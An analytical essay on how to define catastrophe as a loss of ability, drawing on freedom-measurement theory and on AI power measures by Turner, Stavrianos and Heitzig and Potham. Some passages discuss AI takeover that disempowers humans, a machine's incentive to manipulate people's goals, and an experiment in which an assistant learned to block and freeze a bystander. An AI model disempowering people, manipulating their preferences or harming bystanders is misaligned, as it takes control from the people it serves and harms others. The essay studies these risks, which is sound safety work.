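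Weighting goals by simplicity makes the loss in the desert example less erratic. A program that picks out one of 100 sand patterns needs about 6.6 more bits than one that picks out only the desert, so each pattern gets about a hundredth of the desert's weight. If the list contains the 100 patterns and the four places, each place with a weight of 1, the total weight within reach falls from 5 to 2. That is a loss of 1.3 bits, much closer to the 2 bits lost when the patterns are left out than to the 0.04 bits lost when every goal counts equally.

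But the length of a program depends on the programming language. One language might have a short word for "city" and need a long definition for "forest". For any two general-purpose languages, a program of fixed length can translate one into the other, so the lengths of equivalent shortest programs differ by at most a constant, though the constant can be large. If it is 20 bits, switching languages can change a goal's weight by a factor of about a million. Choosing a language with short words for the things people talk about would help, but human languages have those words because of what people care about.

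Weighting goals by simplicity also doesn't discount the goals that extinction achieves. Describing "there are no cities in 2100" takes only a few more bits than describing "there are cities in 2100", so opposite goals get similar weights. Turner's essay avoided this by assuming that goals were about the agent's own actions and observations, and that every goal had a value of 0 if the agent was shut down from the start. Once shut down, the agent could make no further progress on any goal.

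A similar rule for people would make death a total loss for every goal, and extinction the greatest possible loss of ability. Most of us would welcome that result, but we get it only by excluding goals that a death could serve, such as the goal of a soldier who dies to save a town. If all the goals counted concern people's own experiences, people in a sufficiently convincing simulation lose nothing, whatever happens outside it.

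### Goals that people hold or might hold

It seems natural to count only goals that people have held or might come to hold, which would exclude the goals about molecules and probably those about sand patterns. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list from large language models, which already represent many kinds of human goals. Designers would then need statistics about what people in general want, but no information about any particular person.

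People's preferences can also be inferred from the present state of the world, as in work by Rohin Shah and others that Turner and colleagues cite. For example, if the vases in a busy room are unbroken, people must have taken care not to knock them over. This method needs no questionnaires, but it gives most weight to the wishes of those who had the means to arrange the world to their liking.

Lists of past goals have the same weakness. Where girls can't go to school, there will be few records of girls wanting to be engineers. A distribution based on those records would give that ambition little weight, so the ban on schooling would count as a small loss. Counting goals that people *might* hold corrects this, but it requires a theory of what they would want in other circumstances. If those circumstances can be anything, including years of skilful persuasion, people might hold almost any goal,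 and the list is again unrestricted. Economists who measure freedom of choice face a similar problem when they try to say which preferences are reasonable.

A designer also has to decide whether terrible goals count at all, which requires a moral view. Many people have wanted to own slaves, for example, and abolition made them less able to do so. It also let the people they had enslaved achieve a far wider range of goals, so the total would probably rise even with the slave owners' loss included.

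### A prior learned from people

At the far end of the scale, all the weight goes to what humanity actually values. This human-values reading of Turner's definition needs a utility function that nobody has. With the right function, it would handle sand patterns and torture correctly. A wrong function could be worse than a crude list, because the measure would include no other goals that could reveal the mistake. For example, if all the weight is on the city but people want the forest, the measure shows no loss when the forest burns down. Spreading the weight over many goals protects against this kind of error.

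Heitzig and Potham describe a machine that would start out ignorant of people's goals and update its beliefs about them as it watches what people do. The formula for individual power would then use an average over goals, weighted by the machine's current probabilities, instead of a plain sum. By adjusting how fast the machine learns and forgets, designers could choose anything between a machine that preserves people's options in general and an assistant that helps them get what they currently want.

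In the desert example, suppose the machine assigns equal probability to each of the four places being what a person wants. The move to the desert is then a loss of 2 bits, as before. If the machine assigns 97% probability to the person wanting the desert, the loss is 0.04 bits, which is the same effect as dividing the desert into 100 patterns. At 1% probability, the loss is 6.6 bits. With beliefs about what people want included, the measure is no longer agnostic about goals, and it measures how well people can achieve the goals they actually have.

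Their losses then also depend on whether they still want what they lost. Suppose that, after some years in the desert, people give up hope of returning to the city and stop wanting to live there. The machine's estimate of the probability that they want the desert rises from 25% to 97%. Their measured power rises by almost 2 bits, although they still can't go anywhere else. A machine built to maximise this number would have a reason to talk people out of their old goals. With fixed weights, changing what people want would not raise the number unless it also changed what they could achieve.

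Heitzig and Potham also warn that faults in how a machine learns its model of the world, in how finely the model divides the world, or in the choice of goals could lead to wishful thinking by producing "convenient" but inaccurate results. They call for independent attempts to find such faults. People can also have a motive to make the results convenient. For example, a government that resettles its citizens in the desert could count each pattern they can make in the sand as a separate goal, so that they seem able to achieve many goals.

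One safeguard is to fix the goal distribution before the event and use it for both sides of the comparison, so that nobody can shrink the measured loss afterwards by changing the list of goals or the people who hold them. But if the weights describe what people wanted at the time, the measure will also exclude every later change of mind, including those people reach freely. Under a definition meant to cover centuries, later generations' losses would then be judged by their ancestors' wishes.

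## Whether options can be counted without judging them

Economists and political philosophers faced the problem of choosing a list of goals decades earlier, when they tried to measure freedom. They asked whether we can say how free someone is without judging which of their options are worth having. Economists usually describe the person's situation as a *menu*, a set of options from which the person can get any one just by choosing it.

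The standard method in welfare economics values a menu of options by the one the person most prefers. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, illustrates what this leaves out with the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. Under this method, she is equally well placed whether engineering is the only job open to her or she chooses it from a wide range of good careers. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, distinguishes the value freedom has in itself from its usefulness as a means to other things. Anyone who thinks Jill has more of something valuable in the second case needs a way to measure the rest of the menu.

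### A theorem about counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three axioms, which are requirements that a ranking of menus should meet:

- **No choice:** all menus with only one option offer the same amount of freedom, whatever the option is.
- **Some choice:** a menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
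- **Independence:** if an option is missing from two menus, adding it to both doesn't change how they compare.

They also assume that the ranking is transitive, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. The only ranking of finite menus that satisfies all these assumptions is the ranking by number of options.

For example, a person might get to work by train, bus, car or bicycle. By the no-choice axiom, a menu with only the train ties with a menu with only the bus. Adding the car to both preserves the tie, so {train, car} ties with {bus, car}. The car alone also ties with the bicycle alone, and adding the bus to both means that {bus, car} ties with {bus, bicycle}. So {train, car} ties with {bus, bicycle}, although they have no option in common. The same steps work for larger menus, so all menus of the same size tie.

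The some-choice axiom implies that {train, car} offers more freedom than {train}. Adding the bus to both menus preserves this ranking, so {train, car, bus} offers more freedom than {train, bus}. Since all menus of the same size offer equal freedom, every menu of three offers more than every menu of two. Repeating the argument extends the result to larger menus.

Pattanaik and Xu call the axioms plausible and the result a "naive principle", so they weren't recommending counting options as a measure of freedom. If the result is unacceptable, at least one axiom must be wrong.

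Heitzig and Potham's individual power gives the same ranking when people can reach each of their goals with certainty. Their requirement that it doesn't matter which goal a capability belongs to has the same effect as the no-choice axiom, and their rule about capabilities that are equal in two situations is a form of independence.

Independence looks doubtful when options are similar. A menu with only the train offers as much freedom as a menu with only a blue car. If we add a red car to both, the first menu offers a train or a car, while the second offers two cars that differ only in colour. Most people would say the first now offers more freedom.

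But weakening independence doesn't remove the counting. Foster relaxes the axioms one at a time. If the axioms require only that a second option not reduce freedom, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all menus are equally free. If independence also requires only that adding an option to both menus never reverses their order, rankings that count options up to a limit become possible too. With a limit of ten, for example, a menu of ten options ties with a menu of a thousand. All these rankings still ignore what the options are. Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom is mainly responsible for these results, and that it makes sense only for someone who has no information about the quality of the options.

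### Three dreadful options and three excellent ones

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, rejects the no-choice axiom. Suppose you want to walk home from the office. In one case you may only walk normally, and in the other you may only hop on one leg. Each case offers one option, but Sen thinks it absurd to say that you have as much freedom in the second as in the first.

The objection also applies to larger menus. Foster adapts an example from Sen in which counting ranks two menus equally, even though one contains three options called great, terrific and wonderful, and the other contains three called bad, awful and dismal.

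Someone could defend the tie by distinguishing the amount of freedom from its value. On this view, the two menus offer equal freedom, but one person's freedom is worth much more. This is a consistent way to use the word "freedom", but it doesn't help much in defining catastrophe. An event that replaced the three excellent options with the three dreadful ones would be a disaster, but a definition based only on the number of options would not count it as a loss.

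Sen proposed comparing menus using the person's preferences without reducing each menu to its best option. One menu offers at least as much as another if we can pair every option in the second with a different option in the first that is at least as good. Three excellent options therefore offer more than three dreadful ones, and more than a single excellent one. The method gives no answer when one menu has a few excellent options and the other has many mediocre ones. Foster calculates that it leaves about 15% of comparisons undecided when there are five options in strict order of preference. The method also needs a complete ranking of the options, which the many-goals reading of catastrophe was meant to avoid.

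### What a reasonable person might prefer

In 1982, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested using less information than a complete ranking. They considered all the preferences that a reasonable person might have in someone's position, whether or not the actual person has them. An option in a menu is *significant* if at least one of these preferences ranks it above every other option. It is natural to think that adding a significant option increases freedom and adding an insignificant one makes no difference.

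Jones and Sugden proved that these two principles conflict with the no-choice axiom whenever there are two options that all reasonable people rank the same way. For example, suppose every reasonable person would rather walk home than hop. Adding walking to a menu with only hopping increases freedom, so {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}. By the no-choice axiom, {hop} ties with {walk}. But adding hopping to a menu with only walking makes no difference, so {walk} ties with {walk, hop}. Together, these rankings imply that {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself.

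Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, also use the preferences a reasonable person might have, and derive rules for ranking menus from different sets of axioms. One rule counts only the options that some reasonable person would choose from the menu. Foster instead counts the options on the menu plus any others on the whole list for which every reasonable person would find something at least as good on the menu.

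Suppose the whole list consists of Sen's six options, and reasonable people agree only that each excellent option is better than each dreadful one.

| Menu | All options | Options a reasonable person might choose | Foster's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dreadful | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Three excellent | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| One excellent | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| One excellent, three dreadful | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The middle rule doesn't answer Sen's objection. It still gives a tie between the three excellent options and the three dreadful ones, because reasonable people who had to choose among the dreadful ones would choose differently. Strangely, adding an excellent option to the three dreadful ones also lowers the score from 3 to 1. John Stuart Mill thought freedom is valuable because hard choices develop a person's character, and on that view the lower score makes some sense, since the choice is now easy. But if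 the score is meant to measure ability, the rule would count being rescued from the dreadful options as a loss of ability.

A second rule from the same approach avoids both problems. Before comparing two menus, it removes any option that every reasonable person could improve on by switching to the other menu. The three dreadful options then count for nothing against the excellent ones.

Judging which options are reasonable settles much less than a full account of the good would. Six options can be strictly ranked in 720 ways. If three are excellent and three are dreadful, agreeing that every excellent option beats every dreadful one leaves 36 possible rankings, while a full account would leave one. That agreement leaves open whether a great option is better than a terrific one. Similarly, we can agree that no reasonable person wants to hop home even if we disagree about whether teaching is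 a better career than engineering.

But deciding which preferences are reasonable is still a judgment. Jones and Sugden take the set of reasonable preferences as given, and their theory doesn't specify who should decide it. In one version of Jill's story, society regards most occupations, including engineering, as unsuitable for women and removes them from her options before she chooses teaching. If the same society decides what a reasonable woman might prefer, it will find that Jill has lost nothing.

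The measure also depends on the size of the set of preferences. Foster shows that if the set contains only one preference, his count ranks menus by their best option, as standard economics does. If no preference is ruled out as unreasonable, the set contains every logically possible preference. Each menu then makes only its own options unnecessary, so Foster's count equals the number of options on the menu, which is Pattanaik and Xu's measure.

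### Flexibility and unknown preferences

People may also want more options because they don't know what they will want later. The economist David Kreps formalized this in 1979 with a model in which a person chooses a menu now and picks an option from it later, once they know their preferences.

Suppose someone is equally likely to want a beach holiday or a mountain holiday next summer. The holiday they want will be worth 10 to them and the other will be worth 2. Booking the beach now is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 on average, while keeping both options open is worth 10. Flexibility is therefore worth 4, though it would be worth nothing if they already knew which holiday they would want.

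Kreps also proved a result in the other direction. Suppose a person never ranks a menu below a smaller menu it contains, and that whenever adding some options to a menu makes no difference to them, adding the same options to a larger menu containing the first also makes no difference. They then rank menus as if they had a list of possible future preferences, gave each a probability, and valued each menu by the average worth of its best option.

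This average has the same form as attainable utility averaged over a goal distribution, so Kreps's theorem gives some support for measuring ability that way. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. A preference that is likely but has little at stake can produce the same ranking as one that is unlikely but has a lot at stake. So weighting goals by how likely people are to hold them also requires deciding how much satisfying one goal is worth compared with another.

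If every possible ranking of the options is equally likely, a menu's average worth depends only on how many options it contains. Foster shows this for a measure that Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995, taking an option's worth to be the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself. With three options in total, a menu of one is worth 2 on average, a menu of two is worth 2.67, and the full menu is worth 3.

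### Traffic lights in Albania

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about political liberty. Charles Taylor's 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty* attacks the view that freedom is only the absence of interference by others. Taylor imagines a "diabolical" defence of Albania, then a communist dictatorship that had abolished religion. London has far more traffic lights per head than Tirana. Most Londoners don't worship in public, and those who do mostly go once a week, but traffic lights hold people up every day. If we just count restricted acts, Albania may come out freer than Britain.

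Taylor finds this absurd because the restrictions differ in the significance of what they block. Religion is central to how many people understand their lives, whereas waiting at a junction hardly affects anything they care about. On this view, we can't compare restrictions without judging which human purposes matter more. Taylor also argues that people can be wrong about their own purposes, and that spite or an irrational fear can therefore obstruct freedom too.

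Ian Carter, a political philosopher, replied in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) that counting properly doesn't favour Albania. Carter measures actions by their physical extent in space and time, and counts combinations of actions that a person could perform together. When a robber says "your money or your life", for example, the victim can still keep the money or stay alive, but can't do both. A red light delays a journey by a minute and leaves almost every plan for the day possible, whereas a state that abolishes religion has to stop people from meeting, publishing and teaching, and may imprison those who persist, which prevents them from doing nearly everything else they could have done.

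This is convincing about the real Albania, which also stopped its citizens from emigrating. But it makes the answer depend on how much physical activity a restriction prevents. A ban on a short whispered prayer prevents much less movement than a fence around a large empty field, but could be far worse for a believer. Physical units also don't exclude the sand patterns in the desert example, since raking sand takes up as much space and time as many things people care about.

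Carter also argues for leaving values out of the measurement because freedom has *non-specific value*, meaning that its value isn't just the sum of the values of being free to do particular things. One reason is that people don't know which options will turn out to be important, and a society can't list the discoveries it hasn't made yet. Kreps's holidaymaker knows which preferences are possible, but Carter's argument applies even when nobody can list them. If he is right, an event that destroys many apparently worthless options takes away something of value, even if we can't say what.

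The argument gives us a reason to care about the amount of freedom, but it doesn't show that physical extent is the right measure of it. We can know that some options are much less likely to matter than others without knowing which ones will matter.

Variety is also a problem for Carter, who thought a physical measure could explain why a choice among ten different books seems to offer more freedom than a choice among ten copies of the same book. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* argues that it can't, because variety depends on whether options are *significantly* different, which is a question about value. The books support this criticism, since ten novels and ten copies of one novel differ physically only in the arrangement of ink, and a measure fine enough to detect that difference would also detect scratches on the covers.

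Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), takes a position between Taylor and Carter. Kramer agrees with Carter that freedom depends on what people are able to do, whether or not they want to do it, and that its physical extent counts. But he thinks the measurement must also give more weight to more important options. The fence could prevent a hundred times as much movement as the ban on the prayer and still be the smaller restriction if the prayer is given a thousand times the weight.

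Critics of this approach object that if the amount of freedom already reflects the value of particular options, it can't also show what freedom is worth apart from them, which is what Carter wanted to measure. The objection is weaker if every option keeps some weight, because people then lose some freedom even when they lose an option that nobody values. But someone still has to set the weights in Kramer's approach, and unlike the judgment about reasonable preferences, the weights have to be numbers.

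Carter and Kramer call people *unfree* only when other people prevent them from doing something, so an asteroid strike wouldn't make anyone unfree in this sense. It would still leave people unable to do things, and anyone measuring that loss has the same problem of deciding what to count.

### Lists of capabilities

Sen's alternative to measuring welfare by income is the *capability approach*. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, such as to be well nourished, to read or to have friends. Heitzig and Potham use the word similarly, but Sen's capabilities aren't probabilities. He also includes only things that people value and have reason to value, and the second condition already excludes some options.

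Sen nevertheless declined to draw up a fixed list. He argued that the right list depends on what it is for, and that the people concerned should settle it through public discussion instead of taking it from a theorist. He was willing to use a list for a particular purpose, and contributed to the Human Development Index, which compares countries by health, education and income.

Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who helped develop the capability approach, thinks it can't support claims about justice without a list of the capabilities that matter. Some freedoms are trivial and others are harmful, such as the freedom of rich people to pollute, so a general call for more freedom doesn't specify what to protect. Her list has ten entries: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play;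 and control over one's political and material environment. Each has a minimum level, and more of one can't make up for falling below the minimum in another.

The list is open to revision and leaves each entry to be worked out locally. It also protects opportunities, so someone who has food may still choose to fast. It therefore falls well short of ranking lives, but it gives a much fuller account of what is good for people than the claim that nobody reasonable wants to hop home.

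### Implications for measuring a loss

These positions differ on how to measure the same event, such as a government closing the borders, the universities and every place of worship while filling the shops with 10,000 new kinds of breakfast cereal.

If we count options as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms require, each cereal is a separate option, so people have gained ability. We can avoid this conclusion only by deciding beforehand that all the cereals are one option, which is a judgment about significance.

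Sen's objection implies that counting options is not enough to measure loss, because people could keep the same number of options while every one of them got worse. The measure must also include some information about how good the options are.

If we judge options by reasonable preferences, we need only agree on which preferences to exclude. But a homebody with no interest in religion might reasonably welcome more kinds of cereal in exchange for the freedom to travel and worship. If a change counts as a loss only when it is worse by every reasonable preference, that one person's preference is enough to keep us from calling this trade a loss.

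Kreps's approach can compare sets of options by averaging over the preferences people might later have. People who might want to emigrate, study or worship lose a great deal if they no longer can, while people who might want a new cereal gain a little if one is added. The result depends on how likely each preference is and how much satisfying it would matter.

Taylor considers the loss large because travel, learning and religion matter more in human life than breakfast. This gives the right answer, but it requires ranking human purposes, so the measure is no longer value-neutral.

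Carter's measure would probably also show a large loss, mainly because closed borders keep people out of most of the world. Closing the universities and places of worship would add to the loss only by preventing activity. Anyone who accepts non-specific value should also count the loss of opportunities that nobody has thought of yet.

Kramer would count that physical loss too, but give extra weight to study and worship. The size of the loss would then depend partly on the weights, so people who agreed about every physical fact could still disagree about whether the loss was catastrophic.

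Sen would have the people affected discuss which capabilities the measure should include. Their answer could differ between countries and change over time, which makes it hard to write into a rule in advance.

Nussbaum's list lets us judge this case without counting or averaging. People fall below the minimum for bodily integrity, which includes moving freely from place to place, and for thought, which includes education and religious practice. More cereal can't compensate for either shortfall.

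## Whose abilities are counted

So far, the lost ability has been that of a single person or of humans in general. But the definition has to specify which agents it covers, and how to combine the changes when some agents lose ability and others gain it.

### Humans and other agents

Objective catastrophes, in TurnTrout's sense, affect many kinds of agents, including absent ones, such as fish that could have lived in an empty tank before somebody broke it. This makes sense as a claim about the tank, since we don't need to find a fish that wants to live there to tell that a fish no longer could. Similarly, poisoning an uninhabited island takes something away from anyone who might have settled there.

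Once we count the abilities of agents who aren't present, the list of agents is as open-ended as the list of goals. Draining a fish tank makes it uninhabitable for a fish but habitable for a hamster. Whether this raises or lowers ability overall depends on how much weight we give to possible fish compared with possible hamsters.

A more worrying objection, from Charlie Steiner, is that a machine could avoid every objective catastrophe and still remove humans from power. Steiner thought a powerful machine with its own goal would have an incentive to do this, and called it roughly the worst thing the machine could do to humans without causing an objective catastrophe. Turner replied that the idea of objective catastrophe was just a useful concept, and that the plan wasn't to have a machine optimise for it directly. Turner instead proposed penalising machines for gaining power.

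That reply defends the proposal but leaves a gap in the definition. Suppose humans can achieve 80% of some range of goals and AIs 20%, and a takeover reverses the figures. The average is 50% before and after, so there is no loss under a definition that counts humans and AIs equally.

Counting individual agents instead of kinds could make this worse. Bales notes that AI systems may eventually outnumber people if manufacturers put them in phones, televisions and cars. With ten AI systems for every person, the same takeover would raise the average from about 25% to about 75%, which looks like an enormous gain. It is also unclear how to count AI systems, since a thousand copies running at once might be a thousand systems or one.

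If only humans count, they have lost three-quarters of their ability. Most people would want that answer, but it depends on taking the human side in a contest for control. If only AIs count, the takeover is a great success, and if only large wild animals count, the spread of humans across the Earth was probably a catastrophe. Taking our own side may be justified, but a measure of ability can't justify it, because we have to choose whose ability counts before we can measure it.

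### Humanity together and humans one by one

Even if we count only humans, there are billions of them, but Turner's essay mostly treats humanity as a single agent. That agent hasn't suffered a catastrophe as long as its long-term attainable utility is still reasonably high. The philosopher Toby Ord does something similar in a passage of *The Precipice* that the research group Convergence Analysis quotes, where he describes our potential as what humanity can achieve "through the combined actions of each and every human".

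This approach includes projects that no individual could carry out, such as ending a pandemic. But it assumes cooperation that people may be unable to arrange. Two countries on the brink of nuclear war could avoid it by disarming together, so their joint ability stays high until they launch their missiles.

Adding up individual abilities avoids that assumption, but it can count the same ability twice. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends Turner's measure of power to several agents. An agent's POWER is the highest expected reward it could get if all the others kept their current strategies, averaged over its possible goals.

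Suppose two passengers want the last seat in a lifeboat, and each can wait or run. If only one runs, that passenger gets the seat. If both do the same thing, a coin toss decides. When both wait, either could guarantee the seat by running instead, so each has a POWER of 1, and the total is 2 for a single seat. When both run, neither can do better than the coin toss, so each has a POWER of 0.5, and the total is 1.

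Stavrianos proves that this pattern holds whenever the players' rewards add up to a constant. Their total POWER is never below that constant, and equals it only when every player is responding as well as possible to the others, which is called a *Nash equilibrium*. Turner, who supervised the project, had expected the total to stay the same and at first didn't believe the theorem.

The theorem makes it awkward to measure catastrophe by adding up everyone's power. Total power on the lifeboat halves when the passengers start running, although the boat is undamaged and still has one seat. By this measure, people could seem to lose ability just because they got better at competing. The effect depends on how much their goals conflict. Stavrianos suspects that if everyone wanted the same outcome, they could all have maximum power at once.

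### A measure that protects the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham combine people in a different way. They start from each person's individual power *I*, in bits, and define the power of the whole group as:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*), with ξ > 0

The sum includes every person. Each person's term gets smaller as they gain power, so it measures how disempowered they are. With ξ = 1, someone with no choice adds 1, and someone with 4 bits of power adds 1/16.

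Suppose two people have 2 bits of power each. Their terms are 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1/2, so *P* = 1. If one of them has 4 bits and the other has none, the terms add up to 1.0625 and *P* is about −0.09. Individual power adds up to 4 bits in both cases, but the formula gives the equal pair a higher *P*.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements, several of which a plain sum also meets. *P* must depend only on how much power people have, and not on which person has it. It must rise whenever anyone gains power. If a person is equally powerful in two situations, that person's power mustn't affect which situation ranks higher. Three other requirements rule out the plain sum:

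- **Disempowerment focus:** adding an all-powerful person to the group doesn't change *P*.
- **Inequality aversion:** moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises *P*, as long as they don't change places in the ranking.
- **Limited trade-off:** some losses to one person are so serious that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them.

A further requirement is that delaying everybody's goals by the same factor must never reverse a ranking. This leaves three families of formulas: one that favours the most powerful people, the plain sum of bits, and one that favours the least powerful. Heitzig and Potham use inequality aversion or the limit on trade-offs to select the last family. Disempowerment focus would be enough by itself, because an all-powerful person would make the total infinite in the other two. Anyone who accepts it along with the rest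 of the list is therefore committed to favouring the least powerful, even though an all-powerful person could never exist.

The parameter ξ determines how strongly *P* protects one person's choices against gains to others. Heitzig and Potham prove that if everyone involved has 1 bit of choice, meaning a free choice between two things, and one person loses it, no gain to *k* other people can make up for the loss as long as *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this protects the person against gains to one other person. Before the loss, the two of them each add 1/2 to the sum used to compute *P*, for a total of 1. Afterwards, the person with no choice adds 1 and the other person still adds a positive amount, so the total is higher and *P* is lower.

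Gains to two others can outweigh one person's loss, though. If three people have 1 bit each, and one loses it while the other two rise to 3 bits, *P* rises from −0.58 to −0.32. With ξ = 2, gains to three others cannot outweigh the loss, and with ξ = 3, gains to seven cannot. ξ would have to be about 33 to protect one person's last choice against gains to everyone else alive.

Preferring two people with 2 bits each to one person with 4 and another with none is a moral judgment. Nothing about goals or probabilities requires it, and someone who cares only about the total will reject it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this, calling ξ a normative parameter, and say they want strong inequality aversion because disempowerment is their main worry. They also accept that some of their requirements may look extreme, and defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights. The judgment is about how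 people should share power, so it doesn't require knowing what they want to do with it.

The formula can score an unequal division of resources higher than an equal one. If two sick people need the same medicine and half a dose is useless, splitting one dose leaves them with, say, 0 bits each, and *P* = −1. Giving the whole dose to one of them, who then has 4 bits, raises *P* to −0.09.

The formula also doesn't account for how long any one person stays at the bottom. Suppose two households each have one person with 4 bits and another with none. In one household they swap places every year, and in the other they never do. Both households get the same score because the formula combines people at each moment before it combines moments. An appendix describes an alternative that first calculates each person's power over a lifetime. Over two years, with ξ = 2, the other parameters at 1 and no discounting,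 the alternative gives about −1.2 for the household that swaps and −2.0 for the one that doesn't. Heitzig and Potham prefer their original order, mostly for practical reasons. For example, it gives a score for each moment, so generations can be compared.

### A dictatorship that preserves the total

The choice of method matters most when power changes hands without disappearing. Suppose a society has ten people who each choose freely among 16 ways of living, which gives each person 4 bits of individual power. Together they can bring about 16^10 combinations, or 40 bits. Then one of them seizes control and decides how everybody lives. The dictator has all 40 bits and the other nine have none, but the society still has every farm, factory and piece of knowledge it had before.

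The table compares this with an AI that takes control and ignores everyone, with ξ = 1.

| Who decides | Humanity acting together | Sum of individual power | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person, for their own life | 40 | 40 | 0.68 |
| A human dictator | 40 | 40 | −3.17 |
| An AI that ignores people | 0 | 0 | −3.32 |

Neither total reflects the dictatorship. One argument for using joint ability is that nobody would have to rebuild anything if the dictator died. But if the dictatorship is permanent, the other nine people never get back what they lost. Joint ability stays at 40 bits only because the joint policies available to the ten include the dictator stepping down, which the dictator won't do.

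The sum can even rise under a dictator. Suppose the dictator lets the other nine live as they like but could overrule them at any time. If we measure each person's ability with everyone else's behaviour fixed, as in the lifeboat example, the nine have 4 bits each and the dictator still has 40. The sum is 76 bits, even though the society has only 40 bits of choices to make.

Heitzig and Potham's measure shows a large loss under the dictator and a nearly equal one under the AI. The difference is 0.15 bits with ten people and would be negligible with a million. By this measure, most of the loss has occurred once nearly everyone is powerless, whether the ruler is a human or an AI.

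Bales, by contrast, holds that when disempowerment concerns the course of civilisation, humanity keeps its influence even if everything depends on the whims of one human dictator. Bales separately mentions the danger that a group of people could use AI to seize power from everyone else, and distinguishes a cruel dictator's loss of control over society from the loss of democratic control. In the example, if an AI overthrew the dictator and ignored everyone, humanity would lose all 40 bits of its joint ability, but nine of the ten people would already have had no ability left.

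Many people believe that a permanent world dictatorship would be a catastrophe. If they are right, a definition based on humanity's joint ability is inadequate. Someone who thinks any human rule is much better than machine rule will find *P* inadequate too. People with these two views could agree on the goals and on how much power each person has.

### Helping one person at another's expense

The same conflict arises on a small scale when a machine serves one person in a place that others share. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, simulated this conflict in small grids with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching a star, in some grids after fetching a key. Both could stand on the star at once, so they weren't competing.

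The assistant didn't know either person's goal. It learned by trial and error to maximise the user's *empowerment*, the older measure of how much a person's actions determine later states. Because the assistant couldn't know how the user would behave, the researchers estimated empowerment as if the user moved at random. They also trained assistants on three related measures, including the number of states the user could reach.

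Yang and colleagues designed four grids by hand and gave the assistant different abilities in each. In one it could walk around and push or pull boxes, and in another it could only push them. In the other two it had no body but could move any box, and in one of these it could also freeze the bystander for four steps. The bystander was worse off in all four grids, whichever measure the assistant maximised.

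In the grid with pushing and pulling, the user started trapped in a corner. The assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which blocked the bystander's way out. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without moving the box, or it could have pulled the box back afterwards, but it had no reason to do either. Where it could freeze the bystander, it learned to do so increasingly often during training, although its objective didn't include the bystander.

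The researchers then made 110 versions of the push-and-pull grid by moving the key and the star. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't use the box to block the way. The 106 cases are weaker evidence than they sound, because the walls, boxes and starting positions were always the same and the assistant's objective ignored the goals that varied. But they do show that the harm didn't depend on a conflict between the two people's goals.

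Yang and colleagues next trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. They had expected this simple change to be insufficient, but it raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. Across all the layouts, the user earned significantly less reward than with the original assistant, while the bystander earned more. Yang and colleagues note that whether this trade is desirable depends on whose interests the assistant should serve.

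Maximising the sum of people's abilities doesn't guarantee protection for bystanders. If blocking a hallway raised the user's score from 1 bit to 3 and lowered the bystander's from 1 bit to 0, an assistant that maximised the sum would block it. Heitzig and Potham's formula would rule this out, even with ξ = 1. Yang and colleagues didn't test a measure of that kind.

The researchers also point out that the harm requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time, and that they trapped the user in a corner to make the contrast as strong as possible, so we can't infer from the experiments how often real assistants would harm bystanders. But land, public office and electricity supplies are bottlenecks too, and a machine that increased the options of one company or government could take control of them without any hostility to the people it shut out.

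### Future people, animals and digital minds

So far, the definition has counted only the abilities of a fixed set of living people. Suppose a virus makes everyone infertile but does no other harm. People alive today can no longer have children or achieve goals that depend on later generations, but they can do most other things as well as before. If only their abilities count, the end of humanity is a moderate loss. Turner's empty fish tank suggests an improvement: a definition that counts absent agents could include people who might have lived.

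Heitzig and Potham's formula shows how hard it is to account for a changing population. If two people have 2 bits each, *P* is 1. If a third person with 2 bits is born, *P* falls to 0.42, although nobody has lost anything. If instead one of the original two dies and is dropped from the sum, *P* rises to 2. If everyone dies, the sum is 0 and *P* is infinite, so extinction gets the best possible score.

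Heitzig and Potham use a fixed list of people, which prevents this result as long as the dead stay on the list with no power. But then someone has to decide whether to list people who haven't been born. If they are listed, anyone who is never born counts like a living person with no choices, and the measure treats a couple's decision against a third child as terrible. Averaging the terms instead of adding them would stop each birth from lowering the score, but it would also break the requirement that an all-powerful newcomer makes no difference, and it would give extinction no score at all. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind in very large settings, and they leave open both population ethics and the question of who counts as human.

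Including animals would change the results even more. Suppose the ten people from the dictatorship example share their world with 100 trout that have 1 bit each. If all ten people lose every choice they have, *P* falls by only 0.25 bits, compared with 4 bits when the trout don't count. Because the formula favours the least powerful, it mostly measures the condition of the trout once they are included. Giving each trout less weight than a person would help, but it would violate the requirement that *P* not depend on who has the power.

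Deciding how to count digital minds is even harder, because people can copy them. If every copy counts, the owner of a data centre could raise the sum of individual power by running a million copies with 4 bits of power each, or drastically lower *P* by running a million with no power.

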